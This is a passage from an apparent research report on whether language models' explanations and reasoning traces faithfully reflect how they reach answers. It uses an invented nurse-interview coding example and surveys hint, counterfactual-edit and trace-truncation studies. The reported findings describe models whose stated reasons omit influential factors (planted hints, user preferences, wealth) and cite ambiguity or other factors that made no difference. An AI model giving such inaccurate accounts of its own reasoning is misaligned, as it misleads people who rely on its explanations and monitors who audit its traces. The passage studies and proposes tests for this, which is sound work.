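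An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would find answers with highlighted words more believable, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system decided. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore separates faithfulness from utility, which is whether an explanation helps people achieve their goals.

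### Omissions and false citations

A rationale can be unfaithful by omitting a factor that changed the model's answer or by citing one that made no difference. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) classify factors by whether they influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentions them.

| | Rationale mentions the factor | Rationale doesn't mention the factor |
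|---|---|---|
| Factor changed the answer | Faithful | Omission |
| Factor made no difference | False citation | Faithful |

Several well-known tests cover only the top row. A model could pass them by mentioning everything in the passage, which would be of little use to an auditor who wants to know what mattered.

### Removing the quotation and the sigh

A researcher can test whether a factor mattered by making a counterfactual edit, which changes only that factor, and asking the model again. Suppose the researcher runs the nurse's passage and two edited versions 100 times each, using the same model, prompt and codebook. The probabilities below are invented.

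| Version | Text | Probability of "reporting seems futile" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "I stopped filing near-miss reports. Nothing came back, and my manager would just sigh." | 0.90 |
| Without the quotation | "I stopped filing near-miss reports. My manager would just sigh." | 0.88 |
| Without the sigh | "I stopped filing near-miss reports. Nothing came back." | 0.35 |

Removing the words quoted in the record changes the probability by only two points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs of each version. Removing the sigh, which does not appear in the record, lowers the probability by 55 points. The record therefore includes a factor that the code did not depend on and omits one that it did.

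The record could still be the same on every run and have support in the text. When the auditor compared it with the transcript, they counted the sigh omitted from the record only as evidence for the rival code, "discouraged by the manager". The edits show that the sigh was the main reason the model chose its code.

In the other interviews, the model may be finding nurses with weary managers and missing many who describe only silence. A hospital that trusts the justification will assume that the model finds nurses who got no response to their reports. It could then underestimate how common the silence is, even though each record looks reasonable by itself.

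Deleting the sigh also shortens the passage, so before drawing this conclusion the researcher should try replacing the sigh with something irrelevant, such as "and my manager worked upstairs". If the probability falls to about 0.35 again, the change in length was not the cause.

The two factors may also substitute for each other. Suppose removing both the silence and the sigh lowers the probability to 0.10. The silence then raises it from 0.10 to 0.35 when there is no sigh, but adds almost nothing when there is one. The test can establish that the code did not depend on "Nothing came back" in the original passage, but not that the model ignored those words.

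### Comparing influence with mention

The general measure compares how much each factor affects the answer with how often the rationales cite it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, define the effect of a concept, such as a job applicant's age, as

effect = average of D(answers to the edited text ‖ answers to the original text)

The average covers the different edits to that concept. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same:

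D = sum of p(edited) × ln [ p(edited) / p(original) ] over all possible answers

For the nurse, the two possible answers can be "reporting seems futile" and any other code. Removing the sigh gives 0.35 × ln(0.35/0.90) + 0.65 × ln(0.65/0.10), or about 0.89. Removing the quotation gives about 0.002.

Matton and colleagues then estimate how often the model's explanations imply that each concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects. It is 1 if the rates rise in step with the effects, around 0 if the two are unrelated, and negative if the explanations tend to cite whatever mattered least. The nurse's passage would score −1 if the rationales always cited the silence and never the sigh. But a correlation computed from only two points is always 1 or −1, so a real test needs a longer passage with more concepts.

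A score like this fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather know whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular task or type of input.

### Editing one concept at a time

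To introduce their method, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was more qualified to be a nurse: a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. The model chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. Its explanations mentioned traits or skills 85 percent of the time and age 62 percent of the time, but they never mentioned gender.

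The researchers then swapped the genders and changed nothing else in the text. If gender had played no part, the model should have kept choosing the younger problem-solver, now a man. Instead it chose the woman 70 percent of the time, and its reasons changed to suit whichever candidate was female. One explanation was now that her age probably gave her more life and work experience.

For the main experiments, the researchers used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. Another model listed the concepts in each question and wrote the edited versions, and the researchers collected 50 answers to each version.

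| Model | Faithfulness, social questions | Faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

These models are old, and the estimates are too uncertain to rank them. For example, GPT-4o's score on the social questions could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86. The individual cases are more informative.

In one question, researchers asked GPT-4o which of two men was generally incompetent, a rich man checking an oven or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Its reluctance to choose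 therefore depended on the mention of wealth, probably because of safety training, although its explanations cited the question's ambiguity. A model that codes interviews about race or poverty might likewise leave passages uncoded and cite ambiguity as the reason.

A medical question resembled the nurse's record even more closely. A 19-year-old had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer more than any other concept in the case, with an effect of 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

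### Planted hints

Concept edits require someone to work out which parts of a text might matter and to change them without altering anything else. Many researchers avoid this by adding a factor, usually a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its explanation includes the hint as a reason.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that features such as a suggested answer could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

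The usual score, set out formally in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), is

score = answers that switched to the hint and credit it / all answers that switched to the hint

Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, doing so in 35.5 percent of cases. They acknowledged a hint containing an answer supposedly taken from a database without permission in 79.4 percent of cases.

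These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. Young measured 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. On the same data from Young, the overall rate was 69.7 percent with one automatic judge and 82.6 percent with another method.

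The result also depends on which text the researcher examines. A rough keyword search found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A structured rationale is part of the final answer, so an auditor who sees only the rationale may miss an influence that appears in the reasoning trace.

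*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested the final answers of eleven frontier models, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the models had to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included but at most once when it was not. If the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as making no difference.

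Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of cases. The other two did so more often, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference.

| Model | Credited influential suggestions | Credited suggestions that made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini would do best on a test that counted only omissions, although its statements barely separate the suggestions that mattered from those that didn't. To penalise both mistakes, Zhou and colleagues used balanced accuracy:

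balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

A model scores 0.50 if it always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or guesses at random. GPT-5 mini scored 0.53, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.66, the highest of any model.

A researcher can accidentally include a hint in a coding prompt. If the instructions to the hospital's model include a remark that many nurses find reporting pointless, the model may be more likely to code doubtful passages as "reporting seems futile". Going by these results, its justification would probably cite the nurse's words and not the remark.

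Hints in background documents are even less likely to appear in a model's account of its reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models by giving them clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. The clues were either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool, and they either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it, for example from a series of emails. When an answer followed the preference, every model's reasoning trace was less likely to record the decision to tailor the answer if the clue came through a tool or was only implied.

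The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. There was a related gap in how often models followed the clue without recording it. Instructing models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this second gap for seven models but widened it for four. If the lead researcher in the hospital study wrote a memo blaming managers, withholding it from the model would be safer than relying on the model to disclose the memo's influence.

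### Influences in ordinary text

A model that learns to disclose planted hints may not disclose ordinary influences as readily. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a training method gained 35 percentage points on hint tests but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and then edits the prompts to find the cause.

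In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short computer program and, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the wrong range for a function that produced random numbers. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but the function did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30 responses, so the model had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

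Another case is closer to interpreting interviews. A model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the words "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. A single word in an interview could similarly change which code a model assigns, while the model gives the speaker's general mood as its reason.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that an edit may change several things at once. Some behaviour is also too unstable to explain, as when a trivial rewording changes a character's name from Sarah to Anna. They filtered out such cases before using the results to evaluate explanations.

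Sometimes a model's own reason suggests what to edit. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked models factual questions, such as which of two films had the director who died later, and gave them a short profile of each candidate answer. The models chose an answer and said what was missing from the profile of one they had rejected. Llama 3.1 8B rejected a 1921 film and said its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of similar length did not change its choice.

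The overall results were less clear. When three small models chose among four options, supplying the missing fact moved the choice to the rejected option more often than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. This did not hold with three other models, or when the original three chose among six options. The most reliable effect was that the irrelevant sentence moved the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected option than to an option the model had not mentioned. Drawing attention to an option can therefore change the answer even if the stated reason played no part.

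About 32 percent of the specific rejections also wrongly described a fact as missing from the profile. An auditor can catch that mistake by reading the text, without rerunning a model, as with any claim about what a nurse did not say.

The same approach would work on rejected codes. Suppose the model's stated reason for rejecting "discouraged by the manager" is that the nurse never describes criticism. The researcher could add "She told me I was wasting her time" and see whether the code changes, then test whether an equally long remark about the manager's office has the same effect. The researcher should also keep the raw replies, because Rastogi found that one version of the software had often recorded a model's choice as the option it had just rejected. Uncorrected, this error would have raised the number of statistically reliable effects from four to six.

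### Ratings that shift with framing

The word "high" in the nurse's record describes the model's confidence, whereas the justification gives a reason for its decision. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested another kind of self-report. Four frontier models from 2025 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and they rated their strain from 1 to 7 at each step.

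The models could also use a tool described as clearing internal buffers and restoring a neutral state. The tool did not make the task possible, and none of the 200 runs in the study succeeded. Even so, the ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points immediately after a model used it. A neutral status check had a smaller effect. An explicit instruction to ignore the soothing language did not remove the effect in two of the four models.

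This doesn't prove that the ratings were unfaithful. Szeider allows that they may accurately track some internal state that the wording can change. Either way, the ratings did not track progress on the task. Szeider did not test confidence in a code, but a researcher could by describing the codebook as "validated" in one set of runs and as a "draft" in another. If the confidence ratings rise while the codes stay the same, an auditor should not use them to decide which passages to reread.

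### Training models to report influences

Models can learn to explain better what influenced them. Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B using inserted words. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say why. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from wanting to help to wanting to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

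The models were first trained to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66. However, their explanations still tended to leave out the words they had correctly identified as influential.

In a separate experiment, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned an insertion if it had changed the answer and left it out otherwise. The correlation between influence and mention rose to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on question types absent from training. But training on random words transferred only weakly to suggestions from a user, and only in Llama. So a model trained to mention one kind of influence may still omit another.

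Zhou and colleagues found a similar gap between recognising an influence and reporting it to the user. After they trained a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning but 0.50, no better than chance, in the final answer. Training the final statement directly, using labels from rerunning the model without the suggestion, worked much better. It raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

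Even then, one of the trained models was wrong in about one response in six. Training only on user suggestions also made the statements less accurate for other sources, so a provider's claim to have trained a model to be faithful would not be enough for the hospital. The researcher would still need to edit a sample of the hospital's own interviews.

### Whether the tests are fair

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a large model. They found that models mentioned hints much more often when allowed to produce more reasoning, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

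This is a good defence of a rationale that names one real influence and omits another. It is a much weaker defence of the nurse's record, because lack of space might explain why the justification omitted the sigh, but not why it included something that made almost no difference.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make a broader objection. They argue that tests based on edits do not suit models' explanations of themselves, because the tests rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified without endorsing:

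- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model makes similar decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. They can give different answers to the same input, and removing a comma can change the result. An edit can also make a passage so unnatural that the model refuses to answer or reacts to the strangeness. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision.

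Researchers can deal with much of this through careful design. They can repeat runs to measure how much the answers vary by chance, and make harmless changes, such as moving a comma, to measure how sensitive the model is to wording. If such changes move the probability of the nurse's code by no more than five points, a drop of 55 points is hard to dismiss as noise. Researchers can also read the edited passages and discard those that no nurse would say.

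Asking for an explanation can affect how the model codes, so the request should stay the same in every run. The model produced the nurse's record in response to a prompt that asked for a justification, so the edited versions need that prompt too if the test is to apply to the same process. If the researcher later drops the justification field to save money, the model may code differently, and the earlier results may no longer hold.

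Factors that work together are harder to deal with. The silence and the sigh can partly replace each other, and a long interview may contain dozens of such combinations, far more than anyone could test. Edits are therefore better at exposing a doubtful reason than at proving that a stated reason is complete. Herrewijnen and colleagues still consider faithfulness important, because they want explanations to help people act and hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

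### What a plausible rationale earns

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to use models' written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not accepting it as an explanation without separate checks. It says that anyone who uses this reasoning to explain a model's decision should also report tests of its faithfulness.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between a model predicting a human decision, giving a believable reason for it, and explaining it. Wang argues that a model that writes believable reasons deserves credit for doing so, but that crediting it with explaining the decision requires evidence that a good storyteller who already knew the outcome could not supply.

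The justification in the nurse's record makes a claim of this kind, because it explains why a person stopped filing reports. Wang's argument applies directly to that claim, and the hospital would need further evidence from the nurse or the ward to support it. Researchers also treat the justification as an explanation of why the model chose the code. Wang does not discuss that use, but it is reasonable to apply the same standard to it.

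One way to apply it is to give the passage and the finished code to a second model, which had no part in choosing the code, and ask it to write a justification. If that justification is as convincing as the original, the original's persuasiveness is not evidence of how the first model decided. The original may still be useful, since *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help observers predict the models' behaviour. But to claim that "Nothing came back" produced the code, the researcher needs results from edited passages, and in the invented example those results point to the sigh.

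## Records kept during the work and explanations given afterwards

When the coding ends, the invented hospital study has several documents about the code assigned to the nurse's words. A file shows that the software sent those words to the model on 9 March and got back "reporting seems futile". In a note from the same evening, the researcher wonders whether the codebook should mention sighs. The model's record contains its justification, which cites the missing response. These documents arose in different ways, so an auditor can rely on them for different things.

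Software saves a log automatically while it runs. If nobody has altered the file, the log can prove what text the model received, under which prompt and settings, and what it returned. It cannot prove why the model returned that answer or that anyone read it. It also leaves out whatever the programmer didn't think to save.

Researchers write working notes, such as journal entries, before they know how the study will end. A dated note is good evidence of what its author thought that day, or at least of what they were willing to write down, but it is weaker evidence of why they thought it.

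Researchers may explain their decisions after the work is done, in a methods section or in answer to an auditor's question about a code. By then they know the result and can fit their reasons to it, perhaps without noticing. The explanation may still be true, and it may lead the auditor to a file that settles the question, but the auditor cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

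A structured rationale is easy to mistake for a record kept during the work because software logs it along with everything else. The log shows that the model wrote the justification on 9 March, but being logged doesn't make the justification more reliable.

### Halpern's six classes in a model pipeline

The table sets each of Halpern's six classes of record beside what a study can save when a model does the coding.

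| Halpern's class | What the study can save | How the record arises |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Recordings, full transcripts, and the exact text the model received | Log, plus the researchers' own files |
| Data reduction and analysis products | The code, quotation, justification and confidence for each passage, the raw reply, and the reasoning trace if the provider releases it | Log |
| Data reconstruction and synthesis products | Drafts of the themes, the list of codes under each, and the final report | Log if a model grouped the codes, otherwise working files |
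| Process notes | Settings, model version and time of each run; human corrections, with reasons | Log for the settings, working notes for the reasons |
| Material on intentions and dispositions | The researchers' proposal, predictions and reflections; nothing clearly equivalent for the model | Working notes |
| Instrument development information | Every version of the prompt and codebook, with the test runs | Log for the wording, working notes for the reasons |

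The justification field takes up a small part of the second row. A human analyst's files in that class would also contain summaries, hunches and abandoned ideas, but the nurse's record has one sentence supporting one code.

The reasoning trace could go in the row for process notes, since it seems to describe how the work went, or in the row for products of the analysis. The second is safer until someone has tested whether the trace affected the code.

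The row for intentions and dispositions is the hardest to fill. Simply Psychology's *Audit Trail In Qualitative Research*, a guide for students, puts the research proposal, field journal and reflexivity notes there, and a model has none of these. A prompt can give the model an outlook. In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) told their model that it was a "world-class" researcher in software engineering and should stay close to what speakers said about their experience. But the prompt is an instrument the researchers designed, and the intentions in it are theirs. The model's own leanings come from its training, and any description it gives of them on request is another output.

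A researcher can instead measure whether the model leans towards a code before it sees any evidence for it. The model has such a leaning if it returns "reporting seems futile" when shown only the nurse's first sentence, "I stopped filing near-miss reports", which gives no reason for stopping. Cutcliffe and McKenna note that Lincoln and Guba did not expect all six classes of record to suit every study, so a missing class is not automatically a fault. However, it leaves an auditor with no early statement of the model's expectations to compare with its findings.

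### Published advice on what to log

Simply Psychology's guide recommends keeping a software log with the program, its version and the features used. It also recommends dated memos, a history of codes that the researchers refined, merged or dropped, and an account of how they handled data that didn't fit a theme. Most of this also applies to a language model, although knowing the version reveals much less about how a model behaves than about how a program that sorts and counts behaves.

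Lu and colleagues, whose QualAnalyzer tool logs every segment and run, define process auditability as an outsider's ability to trace the data analysed, the instructions applied, the output for each unit, and how those outputs became findings. Software can easily record the first three, but the last is harder because the step from a spreadsheet of codes to a theme often happens in a researcher's head or in a meeting.

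*Efficiency with Rigor!* (Gao, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) presents MindCoder, a system meant to capture that step. MindCoder splits the analysis into a chain of prompts, in which the model first produces codes, then groups them into themes and checks them against the data. Analysts can revise the results at each stage and write memos, and the system logs what they do and includes this history in the final codebook. Twelve people tried MindCoder and the commercial program Atlas.ti, and two outside experts assessed the results. People reading the finished analysis found MindCoder's output significantly more trustworthy. The analysts judged trustworthiness more by feel, for instance by whether they could revise the output and trace it to the original text.

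With a chain of prompts, unlike a single prompt, an auditor can confirm from the log that the output of one stage went into the next, but not that the next stage depended on it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers who present traces as evidence of reasoning to test whether the traces reflect how the model decides, and to report what they find. Under this advice, saving the trace is only the first step. Martinez Montes and colleagues criticize a more basic failing, which is that many software engineering studies don't report their prompts or model settings.

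### A reason written after the code

A language model writes text in sequence, with each new piece depending on what came before, so a justification written after a code cannot have caused it. The coding prompt that Martinez Montes and colleagues settled on required the model to return the segment, the codes, an explanation, and a mark for sensitive material, in that order. The model had therefore already written the codes when it began the explanation.

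An explanation given afterwards may still be accurate, since people can correctly describe a decision they have already made. If the model wrote a reasoning trace first, its explanation may also repeat a reason from the trace that influenced the code.

If the model writes its justification before the code, the stated reason can shape the code, but the nurse's opening words may already have determined it. An auditor needs the model's raw reply to know which came first, because software may reorder the fields when it saves them.

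### Cutting the reasoning short

Researchers can test whether text written before an answer affects it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe several such tests, run on a 175-billion-parameter model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. They then shortened each sample to every possible number of sentences, from none to all, and had the model answer from what remained.

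The model's written reasoning changed its final answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions. On the science questions, then, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without writing out any reasoning.

In another test, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30 percent of a population owned a television, and 24 percent of those owners had at least four. When they changed the 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent. That was not one of the answer options, and the model chose 4.67 rather than the correct 7.2. Its answer clearly depended on its reasoning.

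Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the extra text helped just by giving the model more room to compute. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no gain in accuracy, which suggests that the extra room alone did not help. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference, so its exact wording probably did not carry hidden information. How much the model relied on its reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet the model relied on it more there than on any other set except algebra.

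A trace for the nurse's passage might read: "The nurse has stopped filing reports. Nothing came back, so reporting brought no response. The sigh is secondary. The code is 'reporting seems futile'." The researcher could cut the trace after its first sentence and ask the model for the code 100 times. If the model answers "reporting seems futile" about as often as it does with the full trace, it didn't need the sentence about the missing response to reach that code. The silence itself might still have mattered, since the model can read about it in the passage. The researcher could test that by editing the passage.

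### Newer tests and their limits

The 2023 model is long out of date, but later work has found the same dependence on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one step in a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. They used only questions the model had already answered correctly. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 9B, a small open model.

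| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answer after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model's answers depended more on the written steps when the questions were harder. The comparison is not entirely even, because Jia and Mu put wrong numbers into the mathematics questions and wrong statements into the others. When they put wrong statements into the school mathematics, these still misled the model only 6.5 percent of the time, while wrong numbers in harder arithmetic misled it 64.5 percent of the time. The kind of mistake also mattered, since wrong statements in the hard set's computational tasks, including that arithmetic, misled the model only about a fifth of the time.

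When a model answers correctly after a step in its reasoning has been altered, it may have ignored the step, or it may have used the text and corrected the mistake. Jia and Mu had another model sort these cases, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. Across four versions, the share of correct answers attributed to ignoring the step ranged from 4 to 89 percent. Two people who labelled 500 cases agreed far better, and they found that the main prompt had led the sorting model to count too many answers as corrections. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically for reasoning, was misled less often in general, so a test based only on the final answer could make such a model seem to ignore its own reasoning.

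A model's answer may depend on only part of its trace. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) measures a model's confidence in its answer as more of the trace becomes available, and describes a point after which further steps have little effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar work by Boppana and colleagues, who call reasoning "performative" when a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. If the nurse's code is settled by the second sentence of a trace, a thoughtful later paragraph about the sigh may look like deliberation without having affected the code.

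A test can also overstate how much the reasoning influences the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) finds that models tend to follow an answer stated in the trace, even when their own correct working contradicts it. The nurse's trace ends by naming the code. If a researcher changes that last sentence to "discouraged by the manager" and the final code changes too, the model may just have copied the new code. A better test alters the sentence about the missing response and removes the one that names the code.

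*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the possible routes with three letters: P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer. In a faithful case, the prompt affects the answer only by way of the reasoning, P → C → A. In an unfaithful one, there is also a shortcut, P → A. If there is no shortcut, then

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has the reasoning could still learn about the answer from the prompt. A trace that ends by naming the code would do well on this measure regardless of how the model chose the code, which is another reason to remove that final sentence first.

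The standard suits arithmetic better than interviews. Someone coding an interview is supposed to keep looking at the passage, and a few sentences of reasoning can't contain everything that matters in it. Some direct influence of the nurse's words on the code is therefore acceptable, but it becomes a concern when it contradicts the reasoning, as when the sigh produces the code but is dismissed as secondary in the trace.

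This kind of test is also harder to apply to interviews. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), like Jia and Mu, tests only questions the model answered correctly, so that ordinary errors don't confuse the result. The nurse's passage has no agreed answer, so a researcher would have to compare each new code with the model's original one, and rerun the unaltered trace to see how often the code changes by chance.

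### When the provider shows only a summary

All of these tests require the trace itself. Some providers withhold it and show a model-written summary instead, as OpenAI did when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024.

Suppose the full trace for the nurse includes this: "The sigh suggests discouragement. Both codes fit. Futility is first in the codebook, so use that." The summary might be: "Compared the available codes and identified a lack of response to reports." Nothing in the summary is plainly false, but it omits the rival code, the sigh, and the use of codebook order to choose between the codes. The researcher would most want to know about the codebook order, because shuffling the codes would fix that problem.

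The auditor also loses the ability to experiment. Nobody outside the company can shorten or edit the trace without having its text. Putting the summary back into the prompt would test the summary, which the model never used. The summary is itself an explanation written afterwards, and there is no record of what the summarizing system chose to omit. If the provider changes that system, the summaries may change while the coding stays the same.

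The auditor can still change the nurse's words and see whether the code changes, because this test requires only inputs and outputs. For a study that depends on a closed model, the test is a much better use of time than reading the summaries closely. Even a complete trace would not prove that the model used the reasoning in it, but without one the auditor has one fewer way to check.

### How well people explain their own judgements

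A fair assessment of models on these points should also consider how well people do. Wang points out that psychologists have long doubted that people can observe the processes behind their own judgements.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the best-known case that people's explanations of their own choices can be wrong in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, perhaps because they looked from left to right and held off choosing until they had seen the rest. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

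Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a choice often infer a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would. Their explanations are right mainly when the real cause is also the obvious one. The nurse's justification may be of this kind, since most people would guess that someone who gets no answers will stop writing.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. On three of them, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at the time in only about 13 percent of the 354 switched trials. Even counting those who later said they had suspected something, the figure was no more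 than 26 percent.

Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some cited features, such as earrings, that appeared only on the face they had been handed. The researchers compared these explanations with those for genuine choices and found little difference in emotion, detail or certainty. This effect is called choice blindness.

A quick choice between two strangers' faces is very different from months of work on forty interviews, and an analyst would probably notice if someone swapped a central theme. Choosing a single code among hundreds is more like choosing between the faces. An auditor could show a human coder the nurse's passage with "discouraged by the manager" in place of the coder's own label, then ask why they chose it. The auditor could do the same with a model by altering its earlier answer. If either fluently defends the code it did not choose, its defence of the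 original code deserves less weight too.

### When verbal reports are good evidence

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought this pessimism went too far. They argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the quality of a report depends on how the researcher obtains it. People can usually say what they are attending to while they work on a task, and saying it aloud may slow them down without otherwise changing what they do. A report given immediately afterwards, while the thoughts are still in memory, can also be good.

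Reports get worse when the researcher waits, asks about something the person never attended to, or asks why. People asked for reasons may build a theory of themselves, and having to explain as they go can change how they do the task. On this account, the shoppers had nothing to report about the position of the stockings because they had never thought about it.

A human coder who thinks aloud while reading the nurse's words ("nothing came back, so that's futility, though there's the sigh") therefore provides better evidence than one who fills in a justification column a week later. Cutcliffe and McKenna's expert, who can say only that a finding felt right, may be describing fairly accurately what was available to report.

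A model's reasoning trace resembles thinking aloud, but Ericsson and Simon's case for think-aloud reports rests on a theory of human memory and attention, which we cannot assume holds for a language model. We therefore have less initial reason to believe a model's report than a person's. The model's report is much easier to test, however, because the trace is text that forms part of the input to the next step. A researcher with access can cut or alter that text and run the model again, which is impossible with a human coder's thoughts.

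### What a dated series adds

If people misjudge their own reasons, the memos in an audit trail may be rationalisations too. A researcher who writes on 10 March that interview 14 drew their attention to the silence may be wrong about what made them notice it, and someone who witnessed the page can confirm only its date.

A series of dated memos still rules out some later explanations. Suppose the hospital researcher blames managers in a memo of 3 March, interviews the nurse on 9 March, and writes about silence in a memo the next day. The final report credits the change of mind to interview 22, but that interview took place in April, after the change. The dates don't prove that the nurse's interview caused it, since the researcher may also have talked to a colleague that week, but they leave fewer possible causes.

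Early memos are also more valuable than an explanation written at the end because later interviews can prove them wrong. If a researcher predicts on 10 March that night staff will complain most about silence, and the next ten interviews contradict this, the auditor can see whether the researcher dropped the idea, revised it or stopped mentioning it. Twenty memos that repeat one explanation add much less, just as a model's justification is no better supported because it appears on every run.

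A model that codes each passage separately leaves no such series, so its forty justifications cannot show an interpretation developing. The prompt, however, does develop. Martinez Montes and colleagues took their coding prompt through eight versions, testing it against codes that human researchers had already produced. An auditor who has all eight versions can find every change of wording, but only a note written at the time can show which outputs the researchers disliked, and whether they changed the prompt because the codes were wrong or because they had hoped for different ones.

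## What a rationale can predict

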